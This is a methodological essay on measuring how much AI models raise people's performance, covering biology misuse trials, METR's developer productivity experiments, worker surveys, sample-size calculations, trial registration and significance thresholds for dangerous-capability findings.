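The models in Active Site's trial are more than a year old. METR reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and one of the trial's researchers argues there for repeating such trials regularly. Wrong advice and poor prompting, two of the explanations for the weak result, should matter less as models improve.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. This suggests that repeating the cloning task would show more uplift, but not how much more, because novices need more than better advice.

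Recent planning trials also find clear gains, but for experts rather than novices. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports that biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial in which experts with AI earned 64% of the available marks and those without it earned 37%, a statistically significant difference and a ratio of 1.73. None of the plans was fully workable. The two ratios come from different trials, so the lower one doesn't mean that the newer model helps less.

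The newest benchmarks come closer to ordinary laboratory work but still test models rather than people. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI created them because earlier benchmarks used charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may be clearer than what people see at the bench. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan molecular cloning, the task on which the 2025 models gave poor advice. But it gives each model a single fixed request and doesn't measure whether the plans improve anyone's results.

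Models still have some of their old weaknesses. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), they did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, and worse at judging, as an expert could, which approach was most likely to work. Even professionals seem to get less help from AI with practical work. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that researchers in a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT used AI a great deal but found it less helpful in the laboratory.

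The evidence has therefore changed more on the quality of AI advice than on how novices perform in practical work. The estimate of 1.42 for mid-2025 models is probably too low for today's models, especially on tasks like cloning, where the models' mistakes held people back. For virus production and RNA measurement, the case for a large increase is weaker. Fewer than one in five people succeeded at these tasks even with AI, and nobody has yet separated the effect of bad advice from that of a lack of practice at lab work.

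## When the measured gain is too small

Selective publication, weak control arms and closely matched tests usually make the benefit of AI assistance look too large. Outdated models and several other problems usually make it look too small. Even careful studies have these problems, because a good trial takes months and depends on people willing to work without AI.

### Old models and short trials

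Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate how long a task can be, in skilled human time, before AI models fail at it more than half the time. On their tests, which mostly involve software, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, if a trial takes six months to run and six more to publish, its readers have models that can handle tasks about ten times as long as the models participants started with could (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). The published uplift was therefore measured with a much weaker tool than readers now have, although uplift won't have grown tenfold, since people still have to explain what they want and check what they get.

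That figure is still correct for the old models, but it is usually too low for current ones. It can be too high if a newer model has safeguards that block questions the old one answered.

Researchers can't detect this bias from the data of a trial that uses a single model. If participants can switch to new models as these come out, the gain should grow during the trial, but practice would produce the same pattern. Researchers can also test newer models on the old tasks, as Rodriguez and colleagues did after Active Site's trial.

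Trials can also end before people have learned to use the tool. The estimate is then too low for experienced users, and the gain should still be rising in the final weeks. The trials of Microsoft's 365 Copilot and METR's first trial showed little sign of such a rise. A short trial can also overstate the long-run benefit if people try a new tool eagerly and later drop it.

A trial may end before the extra work is finished. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. After six months, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Only a later count can show whether the extra projects lead to more papers. If the scientists finish them at the usual rate, the six-month count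 was too early. If they abandon them or have no time to write them up, the lack of extra papers is a case of low pass-through.

### Control arms that use AI

The control group in the social science trial could get AI elsewhere, and many did. Of the researchers who received Claude Code, 34% used AI for data cleaning, compared with 25% of the control group. The figures were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for robustness checks, which test whether a result survives a change of method. Regular use of coding agents also doubled among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October.

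If using AI cuts anyone's data-cleaning time by 40%, the average saving at those rates of use is 13.6% in the group with Claude Code (34% of 40%) and 10% in the control group. The first group therefore spends only 4% less time than the second. Low uptake reduces the saving from 40% to 13.6%, and the control group's own use of AI reduces it further to 4%.

A university deciding whether to hand out free subscriptions would want the 4% figure, because some of its staff would use AI anyway. But 4% is far too low as an estimate of what AI does for someone who would otherwise have none. When people in the control group also use AI, the estimate moves towards zero, so it would understate any harm as well.

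Researchers can detect the problem if they record how much the control arm uses AI. They can then scale up the result by dividing it by the difference in use between the arms, as Cui and colleagues did for low uptake among programmers. But in this example the difference is only 9 percentage points, so dividing by it would make the random error about 11 times as large.

Anthropic also kept existing users of coding agents out of the randomised groups and followed about 250 of them separately. They produced more research than non-users, and an automated grader gave their work higher marks. That difference doesn't measure uplift, because productive researchers may have adopted agents sooner. But leaving existing users out can make a trial's result too low for the profession as a whole. People who expect a lot from a tool tend to adopt it first, and if they are even partly right, those left for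 the trial have less to gain. A result may be too low for this reason if participants expect less from AI, or do work that suits it less, than the people who declined to take part or already use it.

### METR's late-2025 trial

METR's second trial of experienced developers lost keen AI users and tasks well suited to AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the trial's results. The trial began in August 2025 and produced data from 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Ten of them had taken part in METR's first trial, in which AI made tasks take 19% longer. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

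Developers described each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, and the developers then recorded how long it took. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

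METR thinks these estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One developer from the first trial replied "I'm torn" to the invitation, because they wanted to help but liked AI too much to give it up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

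Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and a minority of tasks. Still, the developers who did not take part probably include the heaviest users of AI, who may be the most interesting to study.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the tasks in that condition. If people tend to give up on the tasks that would take longest by hand, the recorded times without AI are too short and AI appears to save less than it does. A lower completion rate without AI would suggest this.

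"Lower bound" here means that bias probably made the estimates too low, though chance could still have made either one too high. METR also calls the central estimate "a bad proxy for the real productivity impact", partly because of problems that could bias it either way. Developers said that the quality of their finished work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, which a comparison of times does not measure. Some had also moved towards the kinds of work that agents do well, so the tasks in the trial no longer matched the ones they did outside it.

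### How withheld tasks hide a saving

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 60% on the other two.

| | Eight ordinary tasks | Two best tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours without AI | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Hours with AI | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Saving | 10% | 60% | 20% |

The developer can't face doing the two tasks where AI helps most by hand, and so doesn't submit them. The trial then estimates a saving of 10%, half the true figure, even if the randomisation works perfectly. Recruiting a thousand developers who behave the same way would only make the 10% more precise. If AI saved 20% on every task, though, withholding two of them wouldn't change the estimate. The size of the bias depends on how much the benefit varies between tasks and how well developers can predict which tasks will benefit most.

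*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 post by the blogger TFD, looked for such variation in METR's data. The overall speed-up was about 6%. It was 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour less with AI, and 5% on the others. This suggests that developers had some idea where AI would help, but the evidence is weak because TFD did not estimate the uncertainty and favoured a cut-off that made the gap larger. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%.

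TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing data by assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable ones in the sample. This raised the estimated overall speed-up to about 20%. Half is probably too high, since METR thinks only a minority are missing. But the missing tasks may be more favourable to AI than any in the sample. One developer told METR about avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand, a saving of 90%. If many of the missing tasks are like that, 20% could be too low.

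Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would remove much of the incentive to hold back particular tasks. METR expects that this design would also drive away more of the people who refuse to work without AI, and that it would need more participants to detect the same effect.

### Agents that run in parallel

A developer can leave an agent running and do something else, so it is unclear how long a task takes. Suppose a bug would take three hours to fix by hand. With an agent, the developer spends half an hour explaining the problem, leaves the agent to work for two hours, and spends another half hour checking the result. The fix still takes three hours from start to finish. But if the developer works on another project while the agent runs, the fix takes only one hour of attention, a saving of two-thirds.

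Elapsed time doesn't capture the benefit of working on another project while an agent runs. Active time can exaggerate that benefit, because switching back and forth may slow the other project, and a trial that records only the first task would miss the delay. Some participants told METR that this switching made it hard to report their time. METR considers this less serious than the missing developers and tasks, but it regards the recorded times as unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. If a developer's recorded times add up to more hours than the developer worked, some of the tasks must have overlapped.

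### What people say AI does for them

A survey can reach people who would refuse to join a trial because they might have to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. For one of these questions, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, a team would need to hire to replace them.

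The speed figure is probably higher partly because it includes tasks that people would not do if AI had not made them quick, which METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) calls "Cadillac tasks". For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly improve the project.

Even the answers about value may be much too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers but did not. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. It was suspicious of two more. One person seemed to have agents doing a great deal of productive work, although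 METR thought this was a gain in quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They probably knew how badly developers in METR's first trial had misjudged their own speed, which may have made them answer more cautiously. They may also have been too cautious, or AI may help less in their jobs. METR leans weakly towards thinking the staff's lower answers are more accurate.

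Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial, which was running that month, found a slowdown. This is a reason to doubt the respondents' memories, though it doesn't refute them, because the people and tasks were different. With the same question wording, they put the gain at 2 times in March 2026 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The rise is plausible because the tools improved, but the survey can't confirm its size.

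The true gain for participants in either the late-2025 trial or the survey need not lie between the two results. The trial's time savings of 4% and 18% are equivalent to working 1.04 and 1.22 times as fast, well below the survey's range of 1.4 to 2. But the trial measured time on particular tasks in open-source projects, while the survey respondents were different people who reported on the value of all their work some months later.

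Amy Deng at METR has explored another way to find an upper limit, using 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by METR's technical staff. Transcripts record what people did with an agent, so they don't depend on memory. They also include work that nobody would have bothered to do without AI, which is one reason to treat estimates based on them as maximums.

### A new model against an old one

Researchers can avoid asking people to work without AI by giving both groups an AI model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud piloted this design by randomly assigning people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run faster.

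People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The experiment's design removes several causes of understatement. Participants couldn't withhold the tasks that suited AI best, and people who refuse to work without AI had less reason to stay away. Limiting active time also avoids counting the hours an agent spends working alone. And because each person's work fits into eight hours, researchers could repeat the experiment soon after a new model comes out.

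But the 1.8-fold gain comes from replacing one model with another, not from having AI at all. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast on this task as they were without AI, the total gain would be 3.6-fold, but the pilot did not measure how much Opus 4.6 helped. Researchers could estimate the total by multiplying the gains between successive models, but the errors would multiply too. If each of three comparisons were 20% too high, the combined estimate would be 73% too high.

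A speed-up in reaching a fixed score can also differ greatly from the improvement in the final result. Suppose the Opus group cuts the script's running time by 50% in eight hours. The Fable group reaches 50% in 4.4 hours but finds few further improvements, and has cut the running time by 55% after eight hours. The newer model is 1.8 times as fast by the pilot's measure, but after the same eight hours the Fable group's script is only slightly better than the Opus group's.

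Using a single task also has the main weakness of laboratory studies. AI may help more with that task than with most of a researcher's job, so the 1.8 figure may well be too high for ordinary research work. The late-2025 trial used the developers' own work but lost some of the tasks where AI helped most, so its estimate is probably too low.

A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a different substitute for the missing control arm. Engineers would complete a fixed set of tasks with the latest AI, and researchers would compare their times with estimates of how long the tasks would take without it. For example, writing a basic JavaScript interpreter might have taken an engineer in 2022 about 80 hours. The post estimates that testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000, assuming 50 tasks that average an hour each with AI.

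This design would estimate total uplift, which METR's pilot can't, but it would rely on a guess about how long the work takes without AI. If the interpreter would take 50 hours by hand, an estimate of 80 hours overstates the uplift by 60%, however carefully researchers time the people using AI. The guesses will also become harder to check as fewer programmers do such work by hand.

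## Designing an uplift study that will hold up

Many of the errors that make AI's benefit look too large or too small come from how researchers choose the people, tasks and comparison before a study starts. Researchers can prevent most of these errors, but doing so usually makes the study more expensive and sometimes makes it less like real life.

In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners who had faced most of these problems. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of them on misuse, in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and medicine. They sorted the problems into nine challenges, noted whether each threatens a study's internal, external or construct validity, and collected nine kinds of remedy.

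| Challenge | Validity at risk | Main remedies suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some of the routes to a goal | Construct | Shared libraries of tasks |
| It is unclear what the control arm should use | Construct | Agreed conventions for control arms |
| The people of most interest are hard to recruit | External | Phased product launches that work as natural experiments |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI, and that skill changes | Internal, external | Training, and measuring skill in advance |
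| The model changes during the study | Construct, internal | Access to fixed model versions |
| Participants share tips or use forbidden AI | Internal | Monitoring, physical separation, blocked websites |
| Participants know they have AI and expect it to help | Internal, external | Adjustments during analysis |
| Secrecy hides how researchers ran the study | External | Fuller reports for vetted readers |
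| Results date quickly and are hard to compare | External | Nearly all of the above |

The remaining remedy is to run pilots with AI agents instead of people, which can reveal a badly designed task cheaply. Paskov and colleagues consider only one challenge, the changing model, to be unique to language models. The other challenges have precedents in older kinds of trial, though the usual precautions don't always work as well with AI. The interviews can't show how well any of the remedies work.

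### The decision and the people

An uplift study should start from the decision it will inform, because the same tool can have several correct uplift figures, depending on the question. A firm deciding whether to buy licences needs the average effect of offering the tool to its staff. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what a determined attacker could do with it, perhaps after a year of practice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users perform with AI today and how well they would perform a few years after a release.

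Writing the decision down makes it harder for someone to use a laboratory result later as a forecast for an office. It costs little money, but the researchers have to leave some questions unanswered. For example, if a misuse study finds no uplift on one route to a weapon, there could still be uplift on the routes it didn't test.

Choosing the right participants helps avoid measuring the benefit for beginners and applying it to experts, or the reverse. One practitioner studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Attackers won't volunteer, so researchers need stand-ins and a clear definition of who qualifies. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues accepted people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. They invited more than 7,000 people and checked over 2,000 registrations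 by hand to get 527 usable participants across four kinds of weapon.

Recruiting whoever is convenient can make a study overestimate or underestimate uplift, because skilled participants may get more out of a model or may need it less. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that an AI company's employees may have more technical skill than many attackers, and that people with security clearance may know more about the subject.

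### What the control arm may use

Participants in the control arm should have access to whatever they would use without the AI system. The measured uplift will be too large if they have less than that, and too small if they secretly use AI.

Hong and colleagues took strict precautions in the laboratory biology trial. Participants worked on laptops supplied by the study, and the network blocked AI tools for the control arm, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants could read online forums but could not post on them or use email or messaging. The rules also banned research at home. Four of the 76 people in the control arm still later reported occasional AI use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The precautions made the trial less realistic, because a real novice could ask a friend or a stranger for help.

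In an office, researchers can't stop everyone in the control group from using AI on their phones. But they can record how much each group uses AI, and randomise whole teams so that colleagues don't pass tips between the groups. Randomising teams takes more people, because teammates' results tend to be alike. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' results, the sample must be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large.

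Bonuses make participants try harder, as a real attacker might, but they also give the control arm a reason to cheat by using AI. Some practitioners suggest letting people admit to it without penalty at the end of the study, so that the researchers can exclude their data.

### Tasks and outcomes

If researchers pick tasks that suit AI, the gain will shrink when people return to their ordinary work. Drawing tasks at random from real work prevents this. It makes the results more variable, though, so the study needs more people. A shared library of tasks would let researchers split the work of designing good ones and make studies easier to compare, but published tasks may end up in the training data of later models.

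Researchers also have to decide how much of a process a study should cover. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes two options for laboratory work. Participants can follow a clear protocol, which tests hands-on skill, or receive only a goal, which also tests whether they can find the right method. A study of a single step is cheaper and easier to interpret, but it can't measure how much of the benefit carries through to the finished output.

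The main outcome should be as close as possible to what the decision-maker cares about, such as releases rather than lines of code. Otherwise the study may find a large gain on an intermediate measure that never reaches the customer. Finished work takes longer to appear and usually varies more, so measuring it makes the study larger or longer.

Whoever scores the work should not know who had AI. In the biology trial, two couriers collected samples from both groups and shuffled them before the assessors saw them. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations can still affect how hard they try.

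### Training and model versions

Untrained users may miss much of what a model can do, and a study of them will understate what practised users gain. In the biology trial, both arms received four hours of training in using language models, with no examples from the study's tasks. Training both arms matters because a course given only to the AI group might also teach that group something about the subject.

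Training can also make a result too high for some purposes. A firm that hands out licences without a course will probably benefit less than a study of trained staff suggests. Misuse studies more often risk a result that is too low, because four hours is very little compared with the months an attacker might spend.

A model can change during a study without any announcement. A cybersecurity practitioner found that the same model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. An AI company can prevent this by keeping one version available until the study ends. The result then applies to that version, which may be old by the time anyone reads about it. To stay current, Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out during the trial, so their result applies to a changing set of models.

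Researchers who save every conversation from a trial can later use them to check whether newer models give better advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with the biology trial. This cheap update can't show what novices would have done with that advice, but it can help researchers decide whether a new trial is worth running.

### How many people a study needs

For two equal groups and a standardised effect *d*, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

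*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *z*₁ depends on the significance threshold and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The other term, *z*₂, depends on the power and is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With those values the formula is about 15.7/*d*². When people either succeed or fail, with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it becomes

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

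The table gives the result for 80% power at the usual threshold and at a stricter one of 0.005.

| True effect | People per group, threshold 0.05 | People per group, threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 standard deviations | 44 | 74 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 167 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 666 |
| Success rises from 5% to 10% | 432 | 733 |
| Success rises from 40% to 58% | 112 | 189 |

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.6 standard deviations takes about 44 people per group. Detecting an effect a third as large, 0.2, takes about 400, nine times as many, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.53 if split into two equal groups. AI's average effects on learning, after adjustment for publication bias, and on programmers' productivity in enterprises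 were both below 0.2.

Researchers often choose the size of a study based on the effects reported in earlier ones, but selective publication inflates those effects. In the earlier example of an AI tutor, the true effect was 0.2 and the published average was 0.55. A team that planned on 0.55 would recruit 52 students per group and have only about a 17% chance of detecting the tutor's real effect. If the team did detect it, its estimate would be at least 0.38, nearly twice the true effect, and the next team to rely on that estimate would also recruit too few people.

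*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning on an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when a field has no reliable benchmarks. That is more cautious than using published averages, but it still seems optimistic for real work. At the 5% threshold, a study sized for an effect of 0.3 would have less than an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. It is safer to plan on the smallest effect that would change the decision, because a null result is then useful evidence that any effect is too small to change it.

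### When few people succeed

Rare success is a particular problem for studies of dangerous capabilities. The biology trial was too small because its planners expected far more people to succeed. At the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 400 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots to better estimate the control arm's success rate, or longer trials so that more people finish.

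Measuring intermediate milestones can let a study detect an effect with fewer participants. Suppose 5% of people finish a project without AI and 10% finish with it, while 40% reach the halfway point without AI. If AI raises the odds of reaching that point by the same factor as the odds of finishing, 58% will reach it with AI. The study would need about 430 people per group to detect the difference in finished projects, but only about 110 per group to detect the difference at the halfway point.

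The biology trial's milestones came late in each task, so they couldn't show whether someone who missed one had nearly reached it or had barely begun. In cell culture, for example, participants had to keep cells healthy through one round of growth to reach the milestone, and through three rounds to succeed. The researchers later broke the tasks into smaller steps to measure partial progress. A future trial could register those steps in advance, starting with the first step of each task.

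Measuring milestones requires someone to record every step, and a gain at the halfway point may never lead to more finished projects if the last stage is the hard one. Milestones are therefore best measured alongside the final outcome. The detailed records that Romero-Severson and colleagues favour, such as whether participants sent the AI system text or photographs, can also show whether people got stuck because of bad advice or because they never asked for help.

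### Registration and reporting

Registering a study means putting a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data. It guards against selective reporting, because readers can see whether the headline outcome is the one the researchers originally chose. It also leaves a public record of studies that nobody publishes. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed will probably stay unpublished for security or commercial reasons.

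Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began and their statistical plan before they knew who had been in which arm. They drew the random assignment from a public source of random numbers at a time they had named in advance, so nobody could try several assignments and keep a favourable one. After the trial, while still blind to the arms, they lowered the threshold for success in virus production. Registration allows changes like this but makes them visible, so readers can judge whether they could have favoured one result.

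*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers the whole process in 33 guidelines, which fall roughly into six groups.

| Subject | Number of guidelines | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 3 | Register the protocol, choose one main outcome, and state how AI should help and how it might fail |
| Participants | 6 | Define the population, and measure skill in the subject and with AI before the random assignment |
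| Conditions | 4 | Keep everything the same except AI, log its use, and make the intention-to-treat effect the main result |
| Measurement | 6 | Pilot the tasks, score both groups' work by the same rules, and use graders who don't know who had AI |
| Statistics | 6 | Report the size and uncertainty of effects, use a threshold of 0.005 for new claims, and plan subgroup analyses in advance |
| Ethics and reporting | 8 | Obtain consent, record harms, share data and code, disclose funding, and say where the result should not apply |

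The guidelines recommend giving the control group the same interface as the AI group, with the AI features switched off. Otherwise, some of the gain may come from a better-designed program rather than from the AI. The guidelines also note that testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many people as testing whether it helps at all. A study that needs 400 people per group for its main question would need about 1,600 per group to test for that difference.

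The paper acknowledges that following all 33 practices would be expensive and that nobody has yet tested whether doing so produces better studies. Most of the individual practices have long been used in medicine and social science, so the doubt is mainly about combining them and about the practices added for AI.

Uplift researchers can already use a reporting standard from medicine. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) updates the guideline for reporting randomised trials. Its checklist covers the registration number and date, and where readers can find the protocol, statistical plan, data and code. Hong and colleagues followed it in the biology trial. Reports from AI companies often contain much less. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that it is hard to tell from these reports whether participants had a day or a week.

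*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for reporting tests of the models themselves, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. It recommends disclosing how the researchers chose the tasks and participants, what training the participants had, and which safeguards were active. If some details could help an attacker, it suggests that the company show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

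### A strict threshold for benefits and for dangers

The case for a significance threshold of 0.005 is that early studies in a new field set precedents, so false positives do lasting damage. Suppose researchers test 1,000 AI tools, of which 100 really work, and each study has 80% power. At the usual threshold, 80 of the useful tools will show a significant benefit, but so will about 22 of the useless ones, so 22% of the apparent successes will be false. At 0.005, only about two useless tools will pass, or 3% of the successes. Keeping the power at 80% with the stricter threshold takes about 70% more participants.

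A significance threshold of 0.005, stricter than the usual 0.05, is reasonable when someone claims that a tutor works, since a false claim may lead thousands of schools to buy it. The stricter threshold is harder to justify when the claim is that a model is dangerous. Suppose a model raises novices' success at a harmful task from 5% to 10%, and a trial has 432 people per group. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting the increase at 0.05, but only a 50% chance at 0.005. If the company treats a non-significant result as permission to release the model, the stricter threshold makes a harmful release more likely.

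The guidelines partly address this. They tell researchers to treat statistical evidence as a matter of degree and to call weaker results "suggestive", so a result that misses the 0.005 threshold is still some evidence. But a company deciding whether to add safeguards also needs a rule for acting on suggestive evidence, and it should set that rule before seeing the results.

Gupta and colleagues used a demanding rule for declaring danger. In their study, some participants planned a hypothetical attack without AI, some planned with it from the start, and others planned without it and revised their plans with it the next day. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons, and it had to be at least a tenth of the scoring range. The same measure had to meet both criteria for new plans and for revised ones.

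With 20 comparisons, the correction would divide the significance threshold by 20, cutting an 80% chance of detecting an effect to about 41%. If the results for new and revised plans were independent, the chance of detecting an effect in both would be about 17%. The rule partly makes up for this because any one of many measures can trigger it, and it did flag radiological weapons, for which Amazon added safeguards before release. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so an improvement in the revised plans could also have come from the extra day's work.

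A safety trial could instead be required to show that a model is safe. The company would name the largest uplift it could tolerate, and the trial would have to rule out anything larger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already recommends that companies state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and when they set those thresholds. If 5% of novices succeed with or without AI, a trial needs about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points. Under this design, a trial that is too small will usually fail to show that the model is safe, whereas under an ordinary significance test it will usually find no danger.

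### Regular trials instead of one per model

A trial of that size can't fit into a company's release schedule. Luca Righetti, who helped run the biology trial, writes on METR's website that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The biology trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, after a team of four had worked on it for more than a year.

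Righetti proposes running in-depth trials on a separate timetable, perhaps twice a year, each covering several companies' models. Companies would still test every new model with benchmarks, and the trials would show how far those benchmarks can be trusted. The companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials.

He argues that money is less of an obstacle than people assume. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. A benchmark can test many models, but new models now beat most benchmarks within months. He thinks it is harder to find staff who can organise a laboratory, recruit participants and keep a long trial running.

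An adequate trial would cost more, though. The biology trial cost about $12,400 per participant and had too few people to detect a modest benefit. At the same rate, 800 participants would cost almost $10 million. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the actual total should be lower. He adds that giving participants another model is straightforward once they are there, but comparing the models would again take more people.

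The proposal also assumes that a company can act on a bad result after releasing a model. It can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Righetti accepts this limit and advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good safeguards take months to develop. Even with a trial every six months, the length of the software tasks that models can handle would roughly triple between trials at the pace Kinniment and colleagues estimated.

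### A specimen design

Suppose a large insurer is considering an AI assistant for its claims handlers, who spend half their week writing assessments and the rest on calls, visits and approvals. Researchers could randomly assign the handlers to five groups.

| Group | Work | AI assistant | Training and practice | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-task control | Set claims for one day | No | No | 250 |
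| Set-task AI | Set claims for one day | Yes | No | 250 |
| Trained AI | Set claims for one day | Yes | Yes | 250 |
| Field control | Own claims for 12 weeks | Not supplied | No | 360 |
| Field AI | Own claims for 12 weeks | Offered | Yes | 360 |

The test claims are a random sample of last year's real claims, so unusually easy tasks can't explain a gap. Everyone with the assistant uses the same version of the model. The training doesn't cover insurance, and the trained handlers practise for four weeks before measurement begins. Graders check the quality of the assessments without knowing which group wrote them.

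If handlers' average times have a standard deviation of 40% of the mean, 250 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between trained and untrained users with 80% power. In the field, the researchers assign whole teams of ten to keep tips from spreading between the groups, so each group has to be 45% larger.

If the untrained handlers take 20% less time than the set-task control group and the trained handlers take 30% less, a study without training would miss a third of the time a practised user saves. If both groups save 20%, the lack of training would not have lowered the measured benefit.

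Suppose that in the field the group offered the assistant takes only 12% less time per assessment than its control group. According to the logs, its members used AI for 50% of their assessments, while the control group used other AI tools for 10%. Dividing 12% by the difference of 40 percentage points gives a saving of 30% per assessment with AI, the same as in the trained group. Low use and the control group's own AI would then explain the whole drop from 30% to 12%. If the two groups had used AI for 90% and 10% of assessments, the saving per assessment with AI would have been only 15%, and the insurer would need to find out what in the office made the assistant less useful. This calculation is approximate, because handlers will tend to use the assistant on the claims that suit it.

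The researchers also count settled claims. Assessments take half of a handler's week, so a 12% time saving on them frees about 6% of the week, enough to settle about 6% more claims. If the number settled rises by only 2%, something else is holding up the work, perhaps a queue for approvals.

With little extra work, the study could also have the model assess the set claims on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this third condition because it helps to show whether people add anything to the model's answer or just pass it on. A sixth group, with untrained handlers working on their own claims, would show whether training matters as much in the office as it does on set tasks.

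An insurer that can run only one comparison should choose the field trial, because it addresses the question about licences most directly. But the trial alone would not show whether a disappointing result came from poor training, low use or a slow approval process.

A misuse study could use the same set-task groups with harmless laboratory work, but no one can run a field trial of an attack. The nearest substitute is a long, harmless project in which participants plan the work and choose the materials themselves. Hong and colleagues left out laboratory setup and split the work into separate tasks, so a longer project could test whether novices can put the whole process together.

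## Whether to discount findings about dangerous capabilities

If the measured benefits of AI tend to shrink in schools and offices, reports that AI helps people build weapons or attack computers might deserve the same suspicion. The argument has four steps:

1. Measured benefits of AI usually shrink when researchers use stricter methods or study real work.
2. The causes of that shrinkage also affect studies of misuse.
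3. Reported uplift on dangerous tasks is therefore probably too high.
4. Companies and governments should discount it before deciding what to restrict.

The evidence from education and work mostly supports the opening claim, although the gain in customer support was sizeable and METR's late-2025 programming trial probably understated the benefit. But this evidence doesn't justify a standard discount for findings about dangerous capabilities. The average effect on learning was cut by two-thirds to correct for selective publication, while much of the drop between laboratory and office programming probably reflects different work and different measures. Applying either figure to weapons would assume that the same kinds of study have gone unpublished, or that an attack differs from a test in the way that office work differs from a laboratory task.

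### Small trials and mixed incentives

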